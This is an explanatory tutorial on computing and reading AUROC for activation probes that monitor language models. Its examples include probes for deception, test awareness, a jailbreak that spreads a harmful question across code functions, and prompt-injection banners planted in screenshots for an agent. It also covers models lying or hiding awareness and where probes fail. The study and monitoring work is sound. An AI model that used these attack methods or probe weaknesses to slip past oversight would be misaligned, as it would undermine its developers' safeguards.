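# AUROC for safety probes: how to compute it, how to read random-probe baselines at 0.5, and where it fails for rare events

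## What a safety probe is and how its errors are counted

A safety probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and returns a score for how likely a certain risk is, such as deception or a harmful request. Probes need little extra compute because the model already produces these activations when it answers, and the probe adds little more than a weighted sum. Researchers usually judge a probe by the area under its ROC curve (AUROC), a number between 0 and 1. They often report it alongside the AUROC of probes with random weights, which averages 0.5.

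### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. For each token, a layer computes an update from that token and the tokens before it, then adds it to the token's vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer, so a prompt of 100 tokens gives 100 activations at every layer. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, and each vector in its residual stream has 8,192 entries.

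Most probes use a single layer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses one from the middle of Google's model, and McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, in 2025 work for the research programme LASR Labs, used layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B. The usual reason for choosing a middle layer is that early layers mostly represent which words are in the text and the last layers mostly represent which word comes next, though in practice people try several layers and keep what works. The activations of several layers can also be joined into one longer vector, as *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes for Anthropic's probes.

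A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation x by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

For activations with only two entries, a probe with weights w = (2, −1) and b = −1 gives (3, 1) a score of 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 and (1, 2) a score of 2 − 2 − 1 = −1. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. Many probes then map the score to the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which turns 4 into 0.98 and −1 into 0.27. Neither b nor the sigmoid changes which of two activations scores higher, so neither affects AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

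There are two common ways of finding w, and both start from training cases with labels. Positive cases contain the risk that the probe should detect and negative cases do not. Logistic regression treats σ(w·x + b) as the probability p that a case is positive. It charges a penalty of −log p for each positive case and −log(1 − p) for each negative one, and adjusts w and b step by step until the total penalty stops falling. The other method needs no such search. One averages the activations of the positive cases, averages those of the negative cases, and takes the difference:

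w = (mean of positive activations) − (mean of negative activations)

If the two classes form round, bell-shaped clouds of the same width, no other direction separates them better. Real activations rarely have this shape. Some entries may vary a lot with the length or language of a text, and any accidental difference in those entries between the two classes becomes part of w. Logistic regression can learn to give those entries less weight, but it can also fit other accidental patterns. With 8,192 weights and a few hundred training cases, some w almost always separates the training cases perfectly, whatever their labels. People usually add a penalty on large weights for this reason, and a probe's score on its own training cases is very weak evidence of how well it will do on new ones.

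### One score for a whole text

A linear probe gives one score per token, but the person running it normally wants one score per prompt or conversation. The two simplest ways of combining tokens are to take the mean and to take the maximum. (For a linear probe it makes no difference whether one averages the activations first or the scores afterwards. For the maximum the order does matter.)

In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, ten consecutive tokens might ask for something harmful and score 5 each, while all the others score −1. The mean is −0.94, barely above the −1 of a prompt with no harmful request. The maximum is 5, but a harmless prompt with one stray token that scores 5 has the same maximum. A compromise is to average the scores over a short sliding window and take the highest average. With a window of ten tokens, the harmful prompt still scores 5 and the prompt with the stray token scores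 −0.4. Cunningham and colleagues build such a window into the training of their probes because a single token with a spuriously high score could otherwise flag a whole exchange.

The effect is large in practice. Kramár and colleagues trained probes only on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, made by placing requests for help with cyberattacks inside whole code repositories. The linear probe with mean pooling missed 99% of these attacks. The same kind of probe missed 1.7% when they scored each prompt by the highest value of a moving average of its token scores, in which recent tokens count most. But the false alarm rate rose from 0.5% to 13.6% on long harmless prompts, and from 8% to 75% on harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

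The right way to pool token scores depends on the risk, even when texts are long or mixed. When McKenzie and colleagues searched for high-stakes conversations, the plain mean did better than the maximum, the last token and the highest sliding window. They suspect this is because the stakes depend on the whole context, which a few extreme tokens cannot represent. The opposite is true of an attack buried in a code base, where nearly all of the context is irrelevant. Researchers therefore typically test several methods. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026), for example, compares mean, maximum, last-token and sliding-window pooling for a logistic probe. More elaborate probes use attention pooling, which learns from the data how much weight to give each token.

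### What developers use probes for

One common target of safety probes is deception, where the positive cases are answers in which a model misleads someone. A standard example is a simulated trading agent that acts on a confidential tip and then denies it to its manager. Another target is the high-stakes request, which McKenzie and colleagues define as a situation where a wrong answer could do real harm. They trained their probe on about 8,000 synthetic examples and tested it on material that included medical transcripts and mental health discussions. The probe also raised a false alarm by giving a high score to a sentence about someone carrying a food delivery through an emergency exit.

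Jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safety training, are a third target. In one that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the attacker splits a harmful question into pieces that are each harmless alone, spreads them over several functions in some code, and asks the model to put them together and answer.

The fourth is awareness of being tested. A model's written reasoning is an uncertain guide to this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol expressing such awareness in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. It adds that the drop could mean the model is less aware or only that its awareness is less visible. A probe offers a way to check for awareness when the model writes nothing about it. One would fit the probe with test prompts as positive cases and ordinary user prompts as negative ones,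 but it might learn only the style of test prompts and nothing about awareness.

At least three large developers were using probes by the summer of 2026. Google runs them in versions of Gemini open to users, informed by work that Kramár and colleagues published in January on cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their best probes were nearly as accurate as a language model prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a linear probe screens all traffic and passes whatever it flags to a stronger classifier. Over one month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the whole system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. SC Media reported that Anthropic was also adding probes specific to cyber misuse. OpenAI introduced probes, which it calls activation classifiers, with GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra in July. When the activations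 point to harmful content, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company is also using activation classifiers in its expanded monitoring of its models' reasoning and actions.

### Thresholds and errors

In all these systems somebody has to decide which score is high enough to act on. That score is the threshold, and a case above it is flagged. Suppose that a probe has scored nine test cases, four harmful and five harmless:

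- harmful: 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3
- harmless: 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1

The probe is decent but makes mistakes. One harmless case scores 0.8, higher than three of the harmful ones, and one harmful case scores only 0.3.

At a threshold of 0.55, the probe flags three of the four harmful cases, so its true positive rate (TPR), the share of positive cases it flags, is 3/4. It also flags one of the five harmless cases, the one at 0.8, so its false positive rate (FPR), the share of negative cases it flags, is 1/5. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises the TPR to 1, because the probe now flags the harmful case at 0.3. But it also flags the harmless cases at 0.5 and 0.4, which raises the FPR to 3/5. Some papers report the miss rate, or false negative rate, which is 1 minus the TPR. The mean-pooled probe that missed 99% of long attacks had a TPR of about 1% on them.

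Precision is the fraction of flagged cases that are actually harmful. At a threshold of 0.55, the probe flags four cases, of which three are harmful, so precision is 3/4. At 0.25, it flags seven, of which four are harmful, so precision is 4/7. Unlike TPR and FPR, precision is calculated from both positive and negative cases, so it depends on how many of each there are. The base rate is the share of positive cases in the traffic that a probe will see. If real traffic looked like these nine cases, the base rate would be 4/9, which is far higher than is realistic for most safety risks. At a lower base rate, the same TPR and FPR give lower precision.

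### The ROC curve

Nothing singles out 0.55 or 0.25, so one can simply try every threshold. As only the order of the scores matters, nine cases with nine different scores give ten distinct results:

| Threshold | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 0.85 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/2 |
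| 0.65 | 2 | 1 | 2/4 | 1/5 | 2/3 |
| 0.55 | 3 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/5 | 3/4 |
| 0.45 | 3 | 2 | 3/4 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| 0.35 | 3 | 3 | 3/4 | 3/5 | 1/2 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3/5 | 4/7 |
| 0.15 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4/5 | 1/2 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4/9 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical one, with the points joined in order. Its name comes from the study of radar receivers. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the probe flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. You can draw it without computing any rates by going through the cases from the highest score to the lowest, moving up by 1/4 for each harmful case and right by 1/5 for each harmless one. In this example, the moves are up, right, up, up, right, right, up, right, right.

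If a probe ranked every harmful case above every harmless one, its ROC curve would go straight up the left edge and then along the top. Scores unrelated to the labels would give a staircase near the diagonal. The curve also shows when one threshold is clearly worse than another. For example, 0.75 has the same FPR as 0.55 but catches one harmful case instead of three. Lowering the threshold from 0.55 to 0.25 catches the last harmful case but adds two false alarms. Choosing between those two thresholds depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, which the curve doesn't show.

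The harm from each kind of error differs a great deal between systems. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as missed attacks, and false alarms on harmless security questions counted less than half as much as missed attacks. Even within one system, the right threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. Before they turned to probes, Cunningham and colleagues built a two-stage filter. Its first classifier passed about 10% of traffic to the second, whose threshold they set to flag only 0.1% of a public collection of user chats.

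A researcher who has just fitted a probe typically has no such system yet, and wants to know whether one layer works better than another, or whether the risk is detectable in the activations at all. Comparing two probes at the same threshold would be meaningless because their scores have no common scale. Multiplying w and b by ten makes every raw score ten times larger but leaves the ranking unchanged. A weight vector computed as the difference of class means also has no natural threshold. The miss rate at one threshold also doesn't show why a probe failed. When the mean-pooled probe missed nearly all the long attacks, it may have lost the ability to tell them from long harmless prompts, or it may still have ranked them higher while the scores of all long prompts fell below a threshold chosen on short ones.

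The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is appealing because it summarizes the whole curve in one number and needs no threshold. Rescaling the scores doesn't change it. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

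## Computing an AUROC and its margin of error

To compute an AUROC by hand, one pairs every harmful case with every harmless one and finds the fraction of pairs in which the harmful case scores higher. The four harmful and five harmless test cases above form 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. The harmful case at 0.9 scores higher than all five harmless cases. Those at 0.7 and 0.6 each score higher than every harmless case except the one at 0.8, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than two. The harmful case scores higher in 5 + 4 + 4 + 2 = 15 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

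### Why counting pairs gives the area

The ROC curve for these cases takes four steps up and five to the right, which divides the plot into 20 equal cells. Each column belongs to a harmless case and each row to a harmful one, so each cell represents one pair. A cell lies under the curve exactly when its harmful case scores higher than its harmless one. The curve has gone up only once when it steps right for the harmless case at 0.8, so that column has one cell under the curve. The columns for 0.5 and 0.4 have three each, and those for 0.2 and 0.1 have all four. In total, 1 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 15 cells lie under the curve, so the area is 15/20, or 0.75.

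If a harmful and a harmless case have the same score, no threshold can separate them. The curve then moves diagonally and cuts the cell in half, so a tie counts as half a win. A probe that gives every case the same score therefore has an AUROC of 0.5. Some papers leave ties out of their definition. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), which uses probes to find faulty tool calls, defines AUROC as the chance that a faulty call gets a strictly higher score than a correct one. This makes little difference when ties are rare.

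Rounding can produce tied scores more often than one would expect. The sigmoid turns large raw scores into numbers very close to 1, and bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that many language models use, has no value between about 0.996 and 1. Every raw score above roughly 6.2 therefore becomes exactly 1, so a harmful case at 12 and a harmless one at 7 are tied. Computing the AUROC from the raw scores w·x + b is safer.

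Coarse rating scales also produce ties. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) gives the example of a radiologist who rated 58 normal and 51 abnormal brain scans from 1 to 5. Counting ties as half gave an area of 0.893, while a smooth curve fitted to the same ratings gave 0.911. Similarly, a language model that rates risk from 1 to 5 may look slightly worse than it is when compared with a probe.

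The number of wins, 15, also has a name in statistics. It is the Mann–Whitney U statistic, which people use to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another. With n₁ positive and n₀ negative cases, AUROC = U/(n₁n₀). This gives a much faster method for large test sets, where 10,000 cases in each class would make 100 million pairs. One sorts all the cases together, gives the lowest score rank 1, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones:

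U = (sum of the ranks of the positive cases) − n₁(n₁ + 1)/2

In the example, the harmful cases have ranks 3, 6, 7 and 9, which add up to 25. A case's rank counts every case at or below it, including itself and other harmful cases. With four harmful cases, these extra counts always add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. Subtracting them gives 25 − 10 = 15, the number of pairs in which a harmful case scores higher than a harmless one. Tied cases share the average of their ranks.

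### What leaves an AUROC unchanged

Applying the same increasing function to every score preserves the order of the scores and therefore the AUROC. Transforming different cases differently can change which of two cases ranks higher. This can happen when dividing each score by the length of its text, or when standardising the scores of two datasets separately before pooling them.

An AUROC contains no information about the size of the scores. A probe that gives 0.51 to every harmful case and 0.50 to every harmless one has an AUROC of 1, although its scores are very poor estimates of the probability of harm.

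The ratio of positive to negative cases doesn't affect AUROC as long as the kinds of cases in each class stay the same. Replacing each of the five harmless cases with ten copies gives 200 pairs and 150 wins, so the AUROC is still 0.75. Precision at a threshold of 0.55, however, falls from 3/4 to 3/13 because the one false alarm becomes ten. Yeats and colleagues give AUROC's insensitivity to this ratio as a reason for using it to compare language models that make errors at different rates. But adding easier harmless cases would raise the AUROC, so its value is specific to the test cases used.

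### How far apart the two classes are

An AUROC is easier to picture with a simple model of the scores. Suppose that the positive and negative scores each follow a bell curve and that both curves have the same standard deviation. Write d′ for the gap between the two class means, measured in these standard deviations. The difference between a random positive and a random negative score then has mean d′ and standard deviation √2, because the variances of independent quantities add. The positive case wins whenever this difference is above zero, so

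AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| Gap d′ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.998 |

Under this model, widening the gap from zero to one standard deviation raises the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.76, but widening it from three to four adds less than 0.02. The same gain in AUROC can therefore require very different amounts of extra separation. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 requires about ten times as much as going from 0.60 to 0.61.

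Counting pairs does not require the model to be right, as Hanley and McNeil emphasise. If the two classes have different standard deviations σ₁ and σ₀, the formula becomes Φ((μ₁ − μ₀)/√(σ₁² + σ₀²)), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the class means. When the means are equal, this is 0.5 whatever the standard deviations are. *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination* (Grendár, 2025) gives an example with equal means and standard deviations of 0.1 and 3. Nearly every value beyond ±1 comes from the wider class, so the values carry a lot of information about which class a case belongs to. The AUROC is still 0.5, which means only that neither class tends to score higher than the other.

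### Values below 0.5

An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe scores negative cases above positive ones more often than not. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report an example in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They trained a probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, to tell whether the system prompt had asked the model to play an honest or a deceptive person. They then tested the probe on known facts from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie. The AUROC was 0.374, so a deceptive answer outscored an honest one in only 37% of pairs.

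*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports an even lower AUROC, 0.12, on one dataset from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers by open models. In that dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has shown it can answer. The score is for the benchmark's own Mean Probe, which reads layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B.

An AUROC of 0.12 is in a way more informative than 0.5, since something in the activations is correlated with lying. One possible cause is a feature that went along with lying in the training data but goes along with honesty in the test data. Multiplying all the scores by −1 swaps wins and losses, so the AUROC becomes 1 minus its old value. The 0.12 would become 0.88, and the 0.374 would become 0.626.

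It is tempting to flip the sign and report the better number, but only the test labels show that the sign needs flipping. Someone who runs the probe on new traffic has no labels and has to decide in advance whether high scores mean danger. The probe that scored 0.374 on MASK scored 0.984 on another set, where the model tries to convince someone of a falsehood. Flipped for the sake of MASK, it would score 0.016 there. Choosing the sign separately for each test set also means that no probe can ever score below 0.5, so even useless probes average more than that. (Some researchers do this on purpose and call the result the folded AUROC. It then needs a baseline that gets the same treatment.)

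It is fine to choose the sign from training or validation data. Al Zami and colleagues built a direction from the difference between questions a model can answer and questions nobody can answer, each paired with the same denial as the reply. They decided which end should count as lying before any evaluation. In their transfer tests, if a direction's AUROC was below 0.5 on its training set, they reversed it for all the test sets, including those where the original sign was right.

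They also report that a probe trained in the same way at the middle layer ranks the false denials well. But at the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, it catches none of them because their scores are too low. The same could have happened with the long prompts discussed earlier.

### What chance can do with a small test set

An AUROC of 0.75 from nine cases is weak evidence that a probe works. If the scores were unrelated to the labels, the four harmful cases would be equally likely to occupy any four of the nine ranks. Of the 126 possible sets of ranks, 18 give at least 15 wins out of 20, so a useless probe would have a one in seven chance of scoring 0.75 or higher.

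For larger test sets, nobody needs to list the arrangements. When the two classes have the same score distribution and the cases are independent, the AUROC varies around 0.5 from one test set to the next with a standard deviation of

SD = √((n₁ + n₀ + 1)/(12n₁n₀))

*Stable Feature Selection with Applications to MALDI Imaging Mass Spectrometry Data* (2020) states the same result as a variance, which comes from the ranks. A rank picked at random from 1 to N has variance (N² − 1)/12, and the sum of n₁ such ranks, without repeats, has variance n₁n₀(N + 1)/12, where N = n₁ + n₀. Subtracting a constant to get U doesn't change the variance, and dividing U by n₁n₀ divides the variance by (n₁n₀)².

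With 100 positive and 100 negative cases, a useless probe's AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.041 and will fall between 0.42 and 0.58 about 95% of the time. With 10 positive and 1,000 negative cases, the standard deviation is 0.092 and the range is 0.32 to 0.68. The second test set is five times as large, but its few positive cases limit the precision. Even unlimited negative cases would only reduce the standard deviation to 0.091, so a more precise estimate for a rare harm requires more positive cases.

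The formula also helps distinguish a real inversion from chance. The version of the false-denial dataset that Al Zami and colleagues used for Llama had 139 lies and at least 112 honest answers. The standard deviation is therefore at most 0.037, which puts an AUROC of 0.12 more than ten standard deviations below 0.5.

The formula's value can be inaccurate when the two classes have different spreads, even if neither tends to score higher. Grendár simulated the case above, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 3 and 1,000 values in each class. The AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.0155, whereas the formula gives 0.0129. All of this describes how the AUROC of one fixed probe varies across possible test sets. The spread of many random probes on one test set depends on other things and can be much larger.

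### The standard error of a working probe

The formula above doesn't apply to a probe that does separate the classes. Such a probe's AUROC usually varies less, but still much more than the number of pairs would suggest. At an AUROC of 0.90, 2,500 independent pairs would give a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/2,500) = 0.006. But the 2,500 pairs made from 50 positive and 50 negative cases are not independent, because each case appears in 50 of them. If one harmful case has an unusually low score, most of its 50 pairs are ranked wrongly.

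Hanley and McNeil account for this with two additional probabilities. Q₁ is the chance that two random positive cases both outscore the same random negative case, and Q₂ is the chance that one random positive case outscores two random negative ones. Writing A for the AUROC, the standard error is

SE = √([A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)]/(n₁n₀))

One can estimate Q₁ and Q₂ from the scores. To plan a test before there are any scores, Hanley and McNeil suggest Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A), which are exact if the scores follow exponential distributions. For A = 0.90 these give Q₁ = 0.818 and Q₂ = 0.853, compared with A² = 0.81. With 50 cases in each class, the sum in square brackets is

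0.09 + 49 × 0.0082 + 49 × 0.0426 = 2.58

and the standard error is √(2.58/2,500) = 0.032. With 10 positive and 1,000 negative cases, the sum is about 42.7 and the standard error is √(42.7/10,000) = 0.065, roughly twice as large.

The assumed shape of the distributions hardly matters in the balanced test, where two bell curves of equal width would give 0.030 instead of 0.032. It matters more in the unbalanced test, where they would give 0.048 instead of 0.065. So the formula is best treated as a rough guide for planning when the classes are very unequal.

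Halving the standard error of an AUROC takes four times as many cases. Detecting a difference between two probes can also take a large sample. Hanley and McNeil calculate that if the true AUROCs are 0.825 and 0.90, each probe needs its own sample of 176 positive and 176 negative cases for an 80% chance of a significant result, even with a one-sided test at the 5% level.

A 95% interval is usually the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For an AUROC of 0.90 with 50 cases in each class, it runs from 0.84 to 0.96. With 10 cases in one class and 1,000 in the other, it runs from 0.77 to 1.03, but an AUROC can't exceed 1. When the true AUROC is close to 1, the estimates are skewed towards 0.5, so a symmetric interval fits poorly. If a probe ranks every pair correctly, the formula gives a standard error of exactly zero, even with only five cases in each class, when the score is still uncertain.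 The methods in the next part have the same defect.

### DeLong's method and the bootstrap

DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, proposed a method that needs no assumption about the shape of the distributions. For each positive case, one computes the share of negative cases it beats. In the nine-case example these shares are 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. For each negative case, one computes the share of positive cases that beat it: 0.25, 0.75, 0.75, 1 and 1. Both lists average 0.75, the AUROC. The variance of each list, divided by its length, gives that class's contribution to the error:

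SE = √(0.0633/4 + 0.0938/5) = 0.186

The Hanley–McNeil formula gives 0.176 for the same example. It also agrees closely with DeLong's method on real data. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compares them on forty test sets from computer searches for drug molecules, and the largest gaps are in two sets with only 8 and 16 positive cases. With so few positive cases, DeLong's error estimate is itself very uncertain, and the simpler Hanley–McNeil formula may be more stable.

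The bootstrap estimates the standard error by repeated sampling instead of a formula. Given 50 positive cases, it draws 50 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same for the negative cases, computes the AUROC of the new set, and repeats this at least a thousand times. The standard deviation of these AUROCs estimates the standard error, and the middle 95% of them can serve as an interval that never goes above 1. The R package *pROC* uses 2,000 repetitions by default when it compares two curves and keeps the number of positive and negative cases fixed.

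When someone compares two probes on the same cases, their errors are related. A harmful request in very innocent wording will probably get a low score from both. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), Hanley and McNeil's sequel, shows how to use this correlation to get a smaller error for the difference:

Var(A₁ − A₂) = Var(A₁) + Var(A₂) − 2Cov(A₁, A₂)

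Suppose two probes have AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.93 on the same 100 positive and 100 negative cases. Their standard errors are about 0.023 and 0.019. If we ignore the pairing, the difference of 0.03 has a standard error of 0.030, so it is weak evidence that the second probe is better. If the errors in the two AUROCs have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.014, and the difference is more than twice that. The probes' 95% intervals overlap in both cases, so overlap is a bad test of whether one probe is better.

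DeLong's method includes the covariance between the two AUROCs. With the bootstrap, one draws a single set of cases each time, computes both probes' AUROCs on it and records the difference. Al Zami and colleagues do this with 1,000 resamples, using the same ones for every method, and count a difference only if its confidence interval excludes zero.

All of these methods treat the test cases as independent, which is often false for language model data. A researcher might take 50 harmful prompts and sample 20 answers to each, for 1,000 positive cases. If answers to the same prompt tend to get similar scores, these cases contain far less information than answers to 1,000 separate prompts. With a correlation of 0.5 between the scores of answers to the same prompt, a standard approximation gives 1,000/(1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 95 independent cases. Turns from one dialogue and tokens from one text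 cause the same problem.

The bootstrap can handle this if it resamples the larger unit. For dialogues, this means drawing whole dialogues with replacement and keeping all the turns of each one together, both positive and negative. For a test made of matched pairs, such as the same question with an honest and a dishonest answer, the unit is the pair. If many prompts come from a few templates, the unit should probably be the template, and the whole test may then have only six or seven independent units.

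### What the test-set error leaves out

These errors describe how much a finished probe's AUROC would vary across new samples of test cases. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* states that DeLong's method treats the model as fixed and the test cases as independent of the training data. The method doesn't measure how much the AUROC would change if one retrained the probe on other examples.

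Cross-validation mixes the two sources of error. In 10-fold cross-validation, the data is split into ten parts and ten probes are trained, each tested on a different part and trained on the other nine. It is popular with small datasets because every case is used for both training and testing. But the ten results are not independent, because the probes share most of their training data and each probe's test cases are also used to train the other nine probes.

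Many researchers analyse cross-validation results as if they were independent. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, examined 210 studies in leading journals that used cross-validation to compare models, and 97% ignored the dependence. They also simulated pairs of models with equal expected performance, for which a sound test at the 5% level should find a difference 5% of the time. On one of their datasets, DeLong's test found a difference in 21% of cases after a single 10-fold cross-validation, and in 77% after 30 repetitions. Each repetition reuses the same data but is counted as new evidence, so with enough repetitions any chance difference in the sample looks significant. A separate test set not used in training avoids the problem but leaves fewer cases to train on.

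### What "±" can mean

Published AUROCs often come with a "±", and readers tend to take it for a margin of error. It can stand for several quite different things. Suppose that someone trains a probe with five random seeds, tests all five versions on the same 50 positive and 50 negative cases, and gets 0.88, 0.89, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92. The mean is 0.90, and any of these could follow it:

| Quantity after "±" | Value |
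|---|---|
| Standard deviation over the five seeds | 0.016 |
| Standard error of the mean over the seeds | 0.007 |
| Half-width of a 95% interval for that mean | 0.020 |
| Standard error from the finite test set | 0.032 |
| Half-width of a 95% interval from the finite test set | 0.063 |

The largest is nine times the smallest. More seeds would shrink the standard error of the mean towards zero, but the error from the test set would remain because all versions of the probe are scored on the same 100 test cases. The AUROC of a newly trained probe on a new test set varies with both the seed and the test cases, so its standard error is roughly √(0.016² + 0.032²) = 0.036.

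Varying the seed can also be uninformative. A difference of class means involves no randomness, and logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution. If the seed affects only where training starts, all the versions will be practically identical, and the paper may report "± 0.000" for a probe tested on only 30 cases. Unless the seed also selects the training examples, you can learn little from the spread about what another training run would give.

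The spreads reported in recent probe papers are easy to misread. Yeats and colleagues plot the mean AUROC for groups of smaller and larger models with a shaded band of "±1σ", without stating in the caption what varies within the band, though it may well be the models in each group. Natarajan and colleagues report a mean AUROC of 0.689 for their baseline probe, with a standard deviation of 0.165. That standard deviation is taken over ten datasets, on which the same probe scores from 0.374 to 0.984. A reader who mistook it for the uncertainty of one result would conclude that the probe might be no better than chance, when it is very good on some kinds of deception and worse than chance on another.

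The 0.165 figure is also the wrong yardstick for comparing probes. The best single alternative that Natarajan and colleagues selected on validation data raised the mean by 0.032. Both probes were tested on the same ten datasets, so that gain should be judged against the spread of the ten per-dataset differences.

A usable report includes what was varied, how many times, and which measure of spread is given. For the example above, it might read: "AUROC 0.90, 95% interval 0.83 to 0.95 from 2,000 bootstrap resamples of whole dialogues, 50 harmful and 50 harmless, for one trained probe; standard deviation over five training samples 0.016." If this is too long for a table cell, it can go in the caption.

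### Rounding inside the model

The same probe, model and texts can produce different scores on two runs. Computers round after each addition, so the sum of many numbers depends slightly on the order of addition. On graphics processors, this order can change with the batch size (the number of texts processed together). The number format determines how coarse the rounding is. These rounding differences can make the activations differ slightly from the ones the probe saw in training.

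*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, September 2026) measured how much a probe's results change when it is trained in one configuration and tested in the others. Khatri trained 768 probes to recognise positive film reviews or spam messages, using three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, three batch sizes and three number formats. The AUROC changed by at most 0.05 percentage points, or 0.0005 on the scale used here. That is about a sixtieth of the standard error for a probe with an AUROC of 0.90 and 50 cases in each class. The true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% changed by up to 0.34 percentage points.

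Individual verdicts were less stable. Between two runs, 0.076% of the probes' yes-or-no verdicts changed when they read the prompt, and 2.76% changed at the twentieth token of the model's answer. Most of the changes in the answer occurred because the model generated different text. A small rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the model then continues with a different sentence. At the twentieth token, about 0.15% of verdicts changed where the recorded tokens matched in both runs, compared with 12.9% where they did not. The changes went in both directions about equally often (6,671 one way and 6,813 the other), so they largely cancelled out in the overall accuracy.

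For most evaluations, rounding is a negligible part of the margin of error. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive to rounding because they have to work at low false positive rates and on harder cases than spam. The study trained each probe only once, so its results don't show how the effect of rounding compares with that of retraining.

Khatri excluded the runs for one configuration because Gemma-3-4B produces activations too large for float16, a 16-bit format with a maximum of 65,504. From the middle layers onwards, the stored vectors contained no valid numbers. If an evaluation script replaced such values with zeros without warning, every case would get the same score and the AUROC would be exactly 0.5.

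## Choosing the test cases

A probe's AUROC depends on the harmful and harmless cases used to test it. In the nine-case example, keeping only the harmless cases scored 0.2 and 0.1 would raise the AUROC from 0.75 to 1, and keeping only the one scored 0.8 would lower it to 0.25. Examples of a real harm are often scarce, so researchers have limited choice of positives. They can get almost any amount and kind of harmless text, and the AUROC depends heavily on which kind they pick.

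### One probe against four kinds of negatives

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, tested probes for prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material an AI agent reads. In their main experiment, the attack was a banner with a malicious instruction drawn over a screenshot of a web page. They replayed recorded web tasks to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads both images and text, and trained a logistic probe to tell screenshots with the banner from clean ones. They then kept the probe fixed and drew other banners on the same screenshots, in the same position, font and colour. These are the AUROCs for the 20 malicious banners in the test set:

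| Negative cases | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| About 200 clean screenshots | 0.998 | 0.991 to 1.000 |
| Coloured box without text | 0.990 | 0.970 to 1.000 |
| Banner with a harmless instruction | 0.718 | 0.585 to 0.867 |
| Banner with scrambled text | 0.489 | 0.327 to 0.647 |

The probe ranked malicious instructions no higher than gibberish of the same length. When gibberish banners replaced the malicious ones as positives, the AUROC against clean screenshots was again 0.998. The probe seems to have learned mainly to detect banners with text, which was enough in training because no clean screenshot had one.

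The result for harmless instructions is harder to interpret. The malicious banner scored higher than the harmless one on the same screenshot in 18 of 20 tasks, so the probe may respond partly to the banner's meaning. But there were only five harmless instructions, and the probe could be reacting to something peculiar to those five. The gibberish matched the attacks in punctuation and capitalisation as well as in amount of text. Li and colleagues conclude that the probe distinguishes clean screens from screens with this attack, but that the data do not show either that it detects malicious instructions or that it ignores what the banner means.

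They found something similar with malicious text inserted into a page's underlying structure or into a tool's output. Probes trained on these attacks had AUROCs of 0.705 and 0.771 against clean steps. Both AUROCs fell to about 0.36 against harmless inserted text of roughly the same length.

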